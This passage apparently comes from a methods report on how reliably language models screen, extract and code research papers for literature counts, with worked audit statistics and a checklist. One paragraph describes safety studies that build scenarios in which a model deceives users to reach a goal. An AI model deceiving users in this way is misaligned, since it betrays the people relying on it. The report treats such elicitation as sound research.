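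The models agreed much better on whole articles. Article scores from any two models correlated at 0.96 to 0.97, even though Claude and Gemini scored passages about four points lower than GPT-5.1. Articles on perception and movement scored 8.8 points higher than articles on higher cognition, and the gap stayed between 8.5 and 9.0 when the team left out any one model. A constant shift between models hardly affects such a comparison, but it would affect a percentage such as the share of articles above a cutoff. Kucuk and colleagues could not compare the models' agreement with that of human experts because only one expert had coded the passages.

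They also found two ways a prompt can raise agreement without improving the coding. With one early prompt, the models gave 99% of passages the exact midpoint of a band, which made their scores match more often. Other early prompts named the most common band as the default and gave the approximate frequencies the team expected. Removing these hints lowered the agreement score by about 0.04. The BigCloneBench prompt had a similar fault, because it described the problem to the model before asking whether the paper had it.

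Giving each article a single label would have hidden most of the variation in this literature. Only 3 of the 210 articles fell within one band, and 125 (60%) spanned four or more.

### Overstated findings

Authors may also state the same result more firmly in some parts of a paper than in others. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to rate how firmly each article states its main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, authors tended to be more cautious in the discussion than in the abstract or conclusion. These results depend on how one model rates hedged language. If the ratings are right, coding from abstracts makes findings look firmer than they do in the discussion.

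Models can introduce overstatements when they summarize papers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which came from leading science and medical journals. It looked for three changes: dropping the numbers or groups a result applied to, moving a result from the past to the present tense, and turning a result into a recommendation. For example, a statement that a drug "reduced symptoms in 40% of the patients" might become "the drug reduces symptoms".

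Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarized the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries did, and 80 did when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. All ten models are now old, and the evidence sometimes supports a broad conclusion.

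Current models still overstate what papers show. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested six leading systems on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6-Astra was asked directly whether anyone had already studied each question, it correctly judged 98% of them unstudied, but its ordinary answers said so plainly only 8% of the time. The models overstated what related papers had established, yet they recognized most of these overstatements when they checked each paper's full text separately. When Zyskind built the answers from these separate checks, the share of Astra's answers that plainly said the question was unstudied rose to 95%.

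An earlier study of medical abstracts, *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), found the same problem with spin, which means presenting a trial's results more favorably than the data justify. In cancer research, models could detect spin when asked, but it still swayed their reading of the results more than it swayed clinicians and medical researchers. Models also make mistakes when checking claims against their sources. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn research into policy briefs, leading models often labelled partially supported claims as fully supported.

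Researchers should avoid having one model summarize the papers and another code the summaries. It is safer to have a model copy the sentence that reports the result directly from the paper, then answer a separate question about whether the data support the authors' claim.

### From "most studies" to "common"

Even if every label is correct, a reader who learns that 90% of studies found a risk may wrongly conclude that the risk is common or large. Meta-analysts, who statistically combine the results of separate studies, call this kind of tally "vote counting" because each study counts as one vote. They usually reject it because it ignores the size of each effect and the precision of each estimate.

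The textbook section *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example of three studies that all estimate an effect of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in the same direction, but only one result is statistically significant. Someone who counts significant results would call the evidence inconsistent, although the estimates nearly match. Adding studies can make the count more misleading. If an effect is real but each study has only a 40% chance of detecting it, the chance that most studies detect it is 32% with five studies and 15% with 25.

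Tests of AI models can have the opposite problem, because it is easy to run a model many times. If a model recommends a treatment for 50.0% of one group of patients and 50.5% of another, a study with 200,000 prompts per group would usually find a statistically significant difference. A reviewer would then count that study as having found bias, just like a study that found a gap of 20 points.

Vote counting also gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones. Of the 24 studies in Omar and colleagues' review, only 8 met every applicable quality criterion. In 7, the handling of confounding factors was inadequate or unclear.

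A meta-analysis can help when studies disagree. For example, some studies found language models more persuasive than people, and others found them less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Chance would not explain about 76% of the variation among the estimates, so persuasiveness probably differs between settings. On average, the models were about as persuasive as people. Coding this result as "risk not found" because the difference was not significant would confuse matching people with failing to persuade.

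Pooling studies is often impossible. Hölbling and colleagues read 49 papers in full and had to exclude 42, including 4 because the necessary statistics were unpublished. Omar and colleagues did not pool theirs, because the methods and measures of bias differed too much.

### Missing studies and deliberate elicitation

The share of studies that find a risk also depends on which studies are published. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than studies without them. Suppose researchers run 100 studies and 30 find a risk. If all 30 are published but only a tenth of the other 70 are, the literature will contain 37 studies, and 81% of them will have found the risk. Omar and colleagues count 22 of 24 studies as finding bias. Nobody knows the real publication rate, but if all the positive studies and only one in five negative studies had been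 published, the two negative studies would represent ten, and the share among all studies would be 22 of 32, or 69%.

Meta-analysts have tests for missing studies, but these require effect sizes, which a vote count does not have. Hölbling and colleagues used two of these tests. Egger's test, which examines whether smaller studies report different effects from larger ones, indicated that studies might be missing, but the trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many are missing, added none. Language models may be poor at adjusting for missing studies without help. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did, and raises the possibility that they do not adjust for publication bias when they summarize several studies.

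Authors can also select among their own results. A study that tests an unbiased model on ten unrelated outcomes, each at the usual 5% threshold, has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference. If the authors report that difference, a coder who looks for any sign of bias will count the study as positive.

In safety research, the design of a study often makes a positive result likely. To test whether a model can deceive users, researchers may write scenarios in which deception would help it reach a goal, and revise them until the behavior appears. This is a good way to discover dangerous behavior before it does harm, but the share of these studies that find the behavior depends partly on how hard the researchers tried. If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a team that makes 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing it, while a team that makes 100 has a 10% chance. If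 only the first team sees it, a vote count would record a disagreement even though both teams tested the same model.

The result can also depend on the prompt. One study in Omar and colleagues' review found that GPT-3.5 showed biases about age, disability and other characteristics when the prompts contained no context, and that adding context reduced them. That study counts as positive, but a team that had tested only prompts with context might have published a negative result about the same model.

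### What the share can still support

A high share of positive studies is good evidence that a problem can occur and that it is not confined to one laboratory or model. One sound study is enough to show that a language model can treat patients differently by gender. When about 20 studies find demographic bias across many models and tasks, one team's mistake can't explain the results, even if several of the studies are weak. Researchers can also use the list of studies to find the conditions where the problem did not appear, if the coders recorded negative results separately.

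The share can sometimes support a claim about direction. Cochrane, whose handbook guides many medical reviews, accepts vote counting when each study is counted by the direction of its effect, whether or not the effect is significant. It rejects counts based on significance or on subjective rules. openMetaAnalysis' *Vote Counting with the Binomial Test and Wilson Confidence Interval Calculator* repeats an example of Cochrane's suggested wording, in which 10 of 12 studies favored midwife-led care on satisfaction (83%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 95%). If the type of care made no difference, each study would be about as likely to point one way as the other, and a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. The count supports an effect in that direction but doesn't measure its size.

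Reviews of AI risks often lack this neutral midpoint. A study counts as finding gender bias whether the model favors men or women, so unbiased models would not necessarily produce positive results in half of the studies. Reviewers could create a midpoint by fixing the direction in advance. For example, they could ask whether the model recommended less care for Black patients than for white patients with the same symptoms, then count every study that measured this difference, even if the difference was small or reversed.

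## Checks borrowed from systematic reviews

Medical and social-science reviewers developed ways to check coding long before they had language models. They first register a protocol, a dated public plan for searching, selecting and coding studies. Two people code each study independently, and a third settles their disagreements. A flow diagram shows how many studies dropped out at each stage and why. When software excludes some of the studies, people check a sample of what it excluded. The reviewers also publish their labels, ideally with the passages that support them. Researchers who code AI papers can use all of these checks, but with tens of thousands of papers they have to apply most of them to samples.

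### What current guidance requires

In November 2025, four organizations that publish reviews or set standards for them (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) took a joint position on AI. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigor or integrity. Review authors remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI.

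Authors must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or what it found. They should give the tool's name, version and dates of use, its purpose, the evidence that it works for that purpose, its limitations, and any financial interest they have in it. Where practical, they should publish the prompts, outputs and code. They should record the decision to use AI in the protocol.

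The position builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations written by more than 30 people. Thomas and Hair presented them to a US National Academies committee in April 2026, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Under RAISE, reviewers use a tool if strong evidence supports the intended use, use it with extra safeguards if the evidence has gaps, and don't use it if the evidence is weak or missing. For screening and data extraction, reviewers have to validate the tool within their own review and keep the papers used to develop a prompt separate from the papers used to test it.

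Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the community has no agreed threshold for good enough performance. Reviewers can therefore follow all of this guidance and still use a mediocre model, so readers need the error rates. People who count AI papers and publish elsewhere don't have to follow the guidance, though its reporting list would suit them well.

### Registering the plan

A registered protocol lets readers compare what researchers planned with what they did. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, registered their test of three models before running it and reported that all but one of their analyses were in the plan. Gringras and Salahshoor also registered a plan for their audit.

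The protocol for a count of papers should fix the conferences and years, the denominator, the codebook, the model version, the prompt, and the size of the audit sample. Writing a prompt takes some trial and error, so researchers should run a pilot and register the final version before coding the corpus.

*Beyond Accuracy* recommends piloting on 50 to 100 studies and comparing the model with a trivial baseline that excludes everything. A protocol can also include a rule for abandoning the models. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) has people code 10% to 20% of the abstracts first and return to manual screening if the models miss preset targets on that sample.

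### How well models extract information

Early results were poor. In January 2024, *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* (Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo and Elicit, a research tool built on language models, on 11 questions about each of 33 papers. Human reviewers had found an answer for 74% of the 363 combinations of paper and question. On whether a paper contained an answer, kappa between each system and the reviewers was below 0.10. A single run of GPT-4 Turbo matched the reviewers 63% of the time, less than the 74% it would have reached by always reporting an answer. Elicit reported an answer in every case but one.

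The reviewers made mistakes too. The team reexamined 56 doubtful cases, and in 28 of them the system had represented the paper faithfully, often in more detail than the reviewer. Only one reviewer had read each paper, so the test can't measure how well two reviewers would have agreed.

In a later test, Oami and colleagues had three 2024 models, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, extract data from 36 studies of sepsis treatment. They compared the models' answers with data that guideline authors had extracted. Two people graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The models rarely invented data, and most of their errors were missing or incorrect values. When the team ran the extraction three times, the outputs for clinical outcomes were consistent only 45% to 66% of the time.

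Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency tested Llama 3 70B on 24 studies that two reviewers had already coded (*Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*). They rated 68% of its 173 answers as acceptable if a human reviewer had given them. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics paper, reports that AI-assisted extraction was 72.9% accurate on average and that no study had every item extracted correctly.

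Zabaleta and Lin (2026) report the largest of these tests in *SciLitBench*. They reviewed research on automating literature reviews, recorded six kinds of information about 888 papers by hand, and had 22 open-weight models record the same information.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested two of the newest models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children. The models separately extracted 48 items from each study, for $3.22 in total. Two medical students had independently extracted the same items and settled their differences, and a surgical resident had checked the result. The same resident graded the models, knowing which answers came from them. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 items (82%).

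Vivekanantha and colleagues also report that at least one model was fully correct on 365 items (95.1%), but in their results table, the categories in which at least one model was correct add up to only 339 items (88.3%).

| Test | Models | Easier items | Harder items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues | Three from 2024 | Study background: 82–92% without error | Outcomes: 28–81% without error |
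| Simmons and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Study objective: 92% acceptable | Outcomes: 50% acceptable |
| Zabaleta and Lin | 22 open-weight models | Publication year: 97% accurate | Limitations: strongest models found 25% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Study characteristics: both right on 100% | Repeat surgery details: both right on 69% |

The ordering is the same for old and new models. Light checking is enough for a count of publication years or study designs, but a count of papers that report some limitation needs much more.

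Judgements are harder still. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Systematic Review Outcome Classifications in Medical Education?* (Romano, Romano and Rau, 2026), GPT-5 read 32 studies of sepsis training and identified the highest level of benefit each one measured, on a four-level scale from learners' satisfaction to effects on patients. It matched the published review on 16 of them, with a kappa of 0.17. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels. The totals were closer than the individual labels, with GPT-5 putting 59% of studies at the most common level and the reviewers putting 53% there. The study had no second set of human labels, so we don't know how much two people would have disagreed.

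### How well models screen

Large screening tests have produced much better results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a system called otto-SR, which used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, according to the UBC Wiki. The paper reports a test on 32,357 records from five reviews, with the original reviewers' final decisions taken as correct. The system's sensitivity was 96.7% and its specificity 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. It also reran the searches of 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, where the original reviewers had found 64. People verified the additional studies.

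That last result also weakens the test. If published reviews miss many eligible studies, the reference labels for the five reviews probably miss some too, and some of otto-SR's "false positives" may have been correct.

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tests models from 2024 on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, the most sensitive model found every relevant record, while the best human screener found 77.5%. The highest precision was 0.927, but precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to precision in a real search, where relevant records are usually much rarer. A model with perfect sensitivity and 0.927 precision on the balanced set would wrongly keep about 8% of irrelevant records. If only 1% of the records in a search were relevant, about one in nine of the records that model kept would be relevant.

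Results outside medicine are less encouraging. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) compared eight newer models with seven older ones using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement with the reference labels. The average rose only from 0.347 for the older models to 0.365 for the newer ones. Most of the newer models ran on a 5% sample of the 34,528 records, so small differences between models are uncertain. But the gap from the medical results is large, since otto-SR's error rates would give a coefficient of about 0.82 if 5% of records were relevant.

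Huotala and colleagues found that scores differed more between reviews than between models, so the topics and criteria probably account for much of the gap. AI safety will probably resemble software engineering more than medicine, because its terms are looser than medicine's. Detailed criteria help. When Zabaleta and Lin added explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria to a generic prompt, a screening score that favors sensitivity rose by 28.8%.

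Even otto-SR's error rates would turn a true share of 3% into a reported 4.9%. Medical reviewers can tolerate this because they read the full text of every paper the screen keeps, but a count taken directly from the screen would need correcting.

### Whether two models can replace two reviewers

Systematic reviews use two reviewers because two people tend to make different mistakes. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies. If a second person independently missed 13%, both would miss only 1.7% of relevant studies.

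Models share more of their mistakes than that calculation assumes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and give a formula for how often both are wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose each model misses 10% of the relevant papers. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same 1%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers. If a correlation that size applied here, both would miss the same 3.25%.

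Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only modestly. In tests that read the models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In the example, that would lower the share that both models miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. The two models' own error rates mattered more. Models from different companies may also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

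Vivekanantha and colleagues' results show the same pattern. GPT-5.2 fell short on 56 of the 384 items and Gemini 3 Pro on 58. If those failures were unrelated, the two models would have fallen short on about 8 of the same items, but they did so on 45. Some items are hard to extract, and the reference answers may be wrong on others. Either way, comparing the two models would often fail to flag items that a person needs to check.

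Adding more models has limited value. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine models agreed on 319 items, but 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so coding paper topics may be easier.

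Two models therefore can't replace two reviewers. A model can reasonably serve as the second reviewer beside a person, which Flemyng and colleagues suggest for rapid reviews with only one human screener. Reviewers can also use several models to choose which papers people read. Hilkenmeier and colleagues accepted a label only when three models agreed and sent the other abstracts to a person. On six datasets, the models agreed on about four abstracts in five. In the largest dataset, precision was 0.84 on the abstracts where the models agreed, compared with 0.58 for a majority vote on all abstracts. Part of that gain comes from leaving out the hard abstracts. Among the abstracts where the models agreed in one smaller dataset, they still missed 15% of the relevant ones.

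For this reason, *Beyond Accuracy* recommends that people also check a sample of the unanimous decisions. In the review *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), two models screened records without seeing each other's answers. The review likewise treats their agreement as evidence of consistency, not of accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human labels. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Someone coding papers could ask in separate prompts whether a paper's main subject is safety and whether it is something else. The test can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, so a low rate of contradictions is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

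Disagreements between people and models can also reveal human errors. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* describes mistakes that researchers found in their own decisions only because the models had flagged the studies. Anyone who corrects human labels this way should also recheck some labels that matched every model's.

### Three human checks in AI safety

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 mitigations, which are actions that organizations could take to reduce risks from AI. They took these from 13 documents, including government guidance and a draft EU code of practice, and sorted them into four categories and 23 subcategories. They tried using language models to find the mitigations in each document and recommend a category for each one.

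For each document, the team compared the models' list of mitigations with one an author had made by hand. An author also reviewed every category the models recommended, including the reason given for it, and accepted or changed the category. Several authors then cross-checked the work to see whether they were consistent with one another.

The comparison of lists showed that the models sometimes invented mitigations, merged separate ones or left some out, so the team concluded that it couldn't rely on models for extraction. The models were more useful for recommending categories, because a person reviewed each recommendation. In the end, people did both the extraction and the classification.

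Extraction errors are particularly harmful here because they change the total number of mitigations. If a model merges two mitigations or invents one, every percentage in the results changes, including the 30% of mitigations that concern governance and oversight. The errors also wouldn't be spread evenly, since two of the 13 documents supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations.

Saeri and colleagues describe these results without giving error rates. Other teams can learn what kinds of mistakes to look for, but can't tell how much a newer model has improved. A count of invented, merged and missing items for each document would have made that comparison possible.

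### Showing where papers dropped out

A flow diagram is easy to produce for a model-coded count, since the program can log every paper. For their review, Zabaleta and Lin report that they found 42,981 records and judged 1,819 relevant from the title and abstract, but had the full text of only 1,012. Removing ineligible papers and duplicates left 888. They lost 807 papers because the full text was missing, about seven times as many as they excluded as ineligible after screening the full text, and a reader who saw only the final count would not know this.

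When a model codes the papers, the diagram needs extra entries for papers without an abstract, failed requests to the model, and answers that the program couldn't interpret. Some of the smaller models that Zabaleta and Lin tested on full papers gave a usable yes or no only about 40% of the time. If a program silently treats unusable answers as "no", it lowers the percentage of papers coded "yes".

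### Working out an audit

Suppose researchers start with 69,000 papers. A cheap model excludes 60,000, and a model given a more detailed prompt labels 3,000 of the remaining 9,000 as safety papers. The researchers report that 4.3% of the 69,000 are safety papers.

People then read 300 random exclusions and find no missed safety paper. This puts the miss rate among exclusions below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding no misses in 300 papers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When no misses are found, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of papers read. But 1% of 60,000 is 600 papers, a fifth of the number the researchers counted.

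A sample of exclusions is also quite likely to contain no missed papers even when the screen has missed a fair number. If the screen had wrongly excluded 120 safety papers, a sample of 300 exclusions would contain none of them 55% of the time. Zabaleta and Lin read 500 of their 36,816 exclusions and found two missed papers. That suggests about 150 misses in total, but anything from about 20 to 530 is plausible. Their screening setup had found every relevant paper in an earlier test, but that test contained at most 52 relevant papers.

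To complete the audit, people also read samples of the papers that the screen kept:

| Group | Papers | People read | Mistakes found | Estimated safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as safety | 3,000 | 400 | 40 wrongly labeled | 2,700, give or take 90 |
| Kept by the screen but not labeled | 6,000 | 200 | 4 missed | 120, roughly 30 to 300 |
| Excluded by the screen | 60,000 | 300 | None missed | 0 to 600 |

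The estimate is 2,820 safety papers, or 4.1% of the corpus. It rises to about 5.0% if the excluded papers include 600 that were missed, which is the audit's upper limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from the excluded papers. Huotala and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 89 seconds to screen one paper, so reading these 900 papers would take each coder about 22 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 would mean reading 1,800 exclusions without finding a miss, which takes 45 hours. Having another model flag suspicious exclusions is a good way to find missed papers, but it doesn't lower the limit much because most exclusions would remain unflagged and unread.

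People can also measure specificity from a random sample of papers that truly lack the label. The number they need is

n = 1.96² × Sp × (1 − Sp) / d²

where Sp is the specificity and d is the margin of error.

| Specificity | Within 2 points | Within 1 point | Within half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 460 | 1,830 | 7,300 |
| 98% | 190 | 750 | 3,010 |
| 99% | 95 | 380 | 1,520 |

The figures in the lower left are too low, because a sample of 95 papers would contain only about one mistake. A margin of two points is also too wide to be much use for a rare label.

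The audit above measures specificity with far less reading. Based on the 400 labeled papers that people read, the model wrongly labeled about 300 of the roughly 66,000 papers on other subjects. Specificity is therefore about 99.5%, with a margin of 0.13 percentage points. A simple random sample would need nearly 10,000 papers to be that precise. The audit needs fewer because it samples only the papers that the model labeled, which include every false positive.

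### Publishing labels and quotations

Researchers should publish one row per paper, with the model's label, the model version, the date, any human label and the passage that supports the decision. Because the project's data file was public, Conmy could show that the count of company safety papers had missed some of his team's work.

A program can search the papers for the quotations, as Caban's did, but it may miss real ones. Spillias and colleagues removed punctuation and capital letters, then searched each paper for close matches. The program failed to find 29 quotations, but people found all but one of them in the papers. Converting a PDF to text can change a passage enough that the search misses it, so people should look for any unmatched quotation before concluding that the model invented it.

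Quotations are much better at exposing false positives than misses, because a paper without the label has no sentence to quote.

Published reasons for decisions can also improve later coding. Zabaleta and Lin gave models examples of full-text screening decisions, and adding the researchers' quotations and one-sentence justifications to those examples raised the average screening score from 0.551 to 0.633.

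### What transfers badly

A fixed protocol suits a field with stable terms, but AI terms change within a few years, and people use the same term for different things. Saeri and colleagues found that "red teaming" and "risk management" refer to different actions by different people in different documents. A search registered in 2020 might well leave out jailbreaks. Researchers who update a count every year should register a rule for changing the codebook, and recode the earlier years whenever they change it.

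Medical reviewers mostly code finished articles, but AI preprints are often revised after they are posted. A label that was right for one version may no longer be right for a later one, and a quoted passage may have been removed. The published data should record which version the model read.

Flemyng and colleagues accept that a tool's successful use in a review of similar scope could help justify using it again, but Huotala and colleagues found that results vary more between reviews than between models. Somebody counting safety papers should therefore test the model on those papers, however well it performed in other reviews.

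### A checklist for a published percentage

For a rare label, the fourth, fifth and sixth questions matter most.

1. What is the denominator, and how many papers dropped out at each stage?
2. Did the researchers fix the codebook, model and prompt before coding the corpus, and do they list later changes?
3. Which model version coded the papers, when, and from abstracts or full text?
4. Did people code a random sample of the same corpus without seeing the model's labels, and did the researchers keep that sample out of prompt development?
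5. What are the sensitivity and specificity for this label, and how many papers is each figure based on?
6. How many excluded papers did people read? If they found no misses, divide 3 by that number and multiply by the number of exclusions to see how many missed papers are still possible.
7. How far does the percentage move after correction, with another model or prompt, or under another reasonable definition?
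8. Can you download the labels and quotations and check ten of them yourself?
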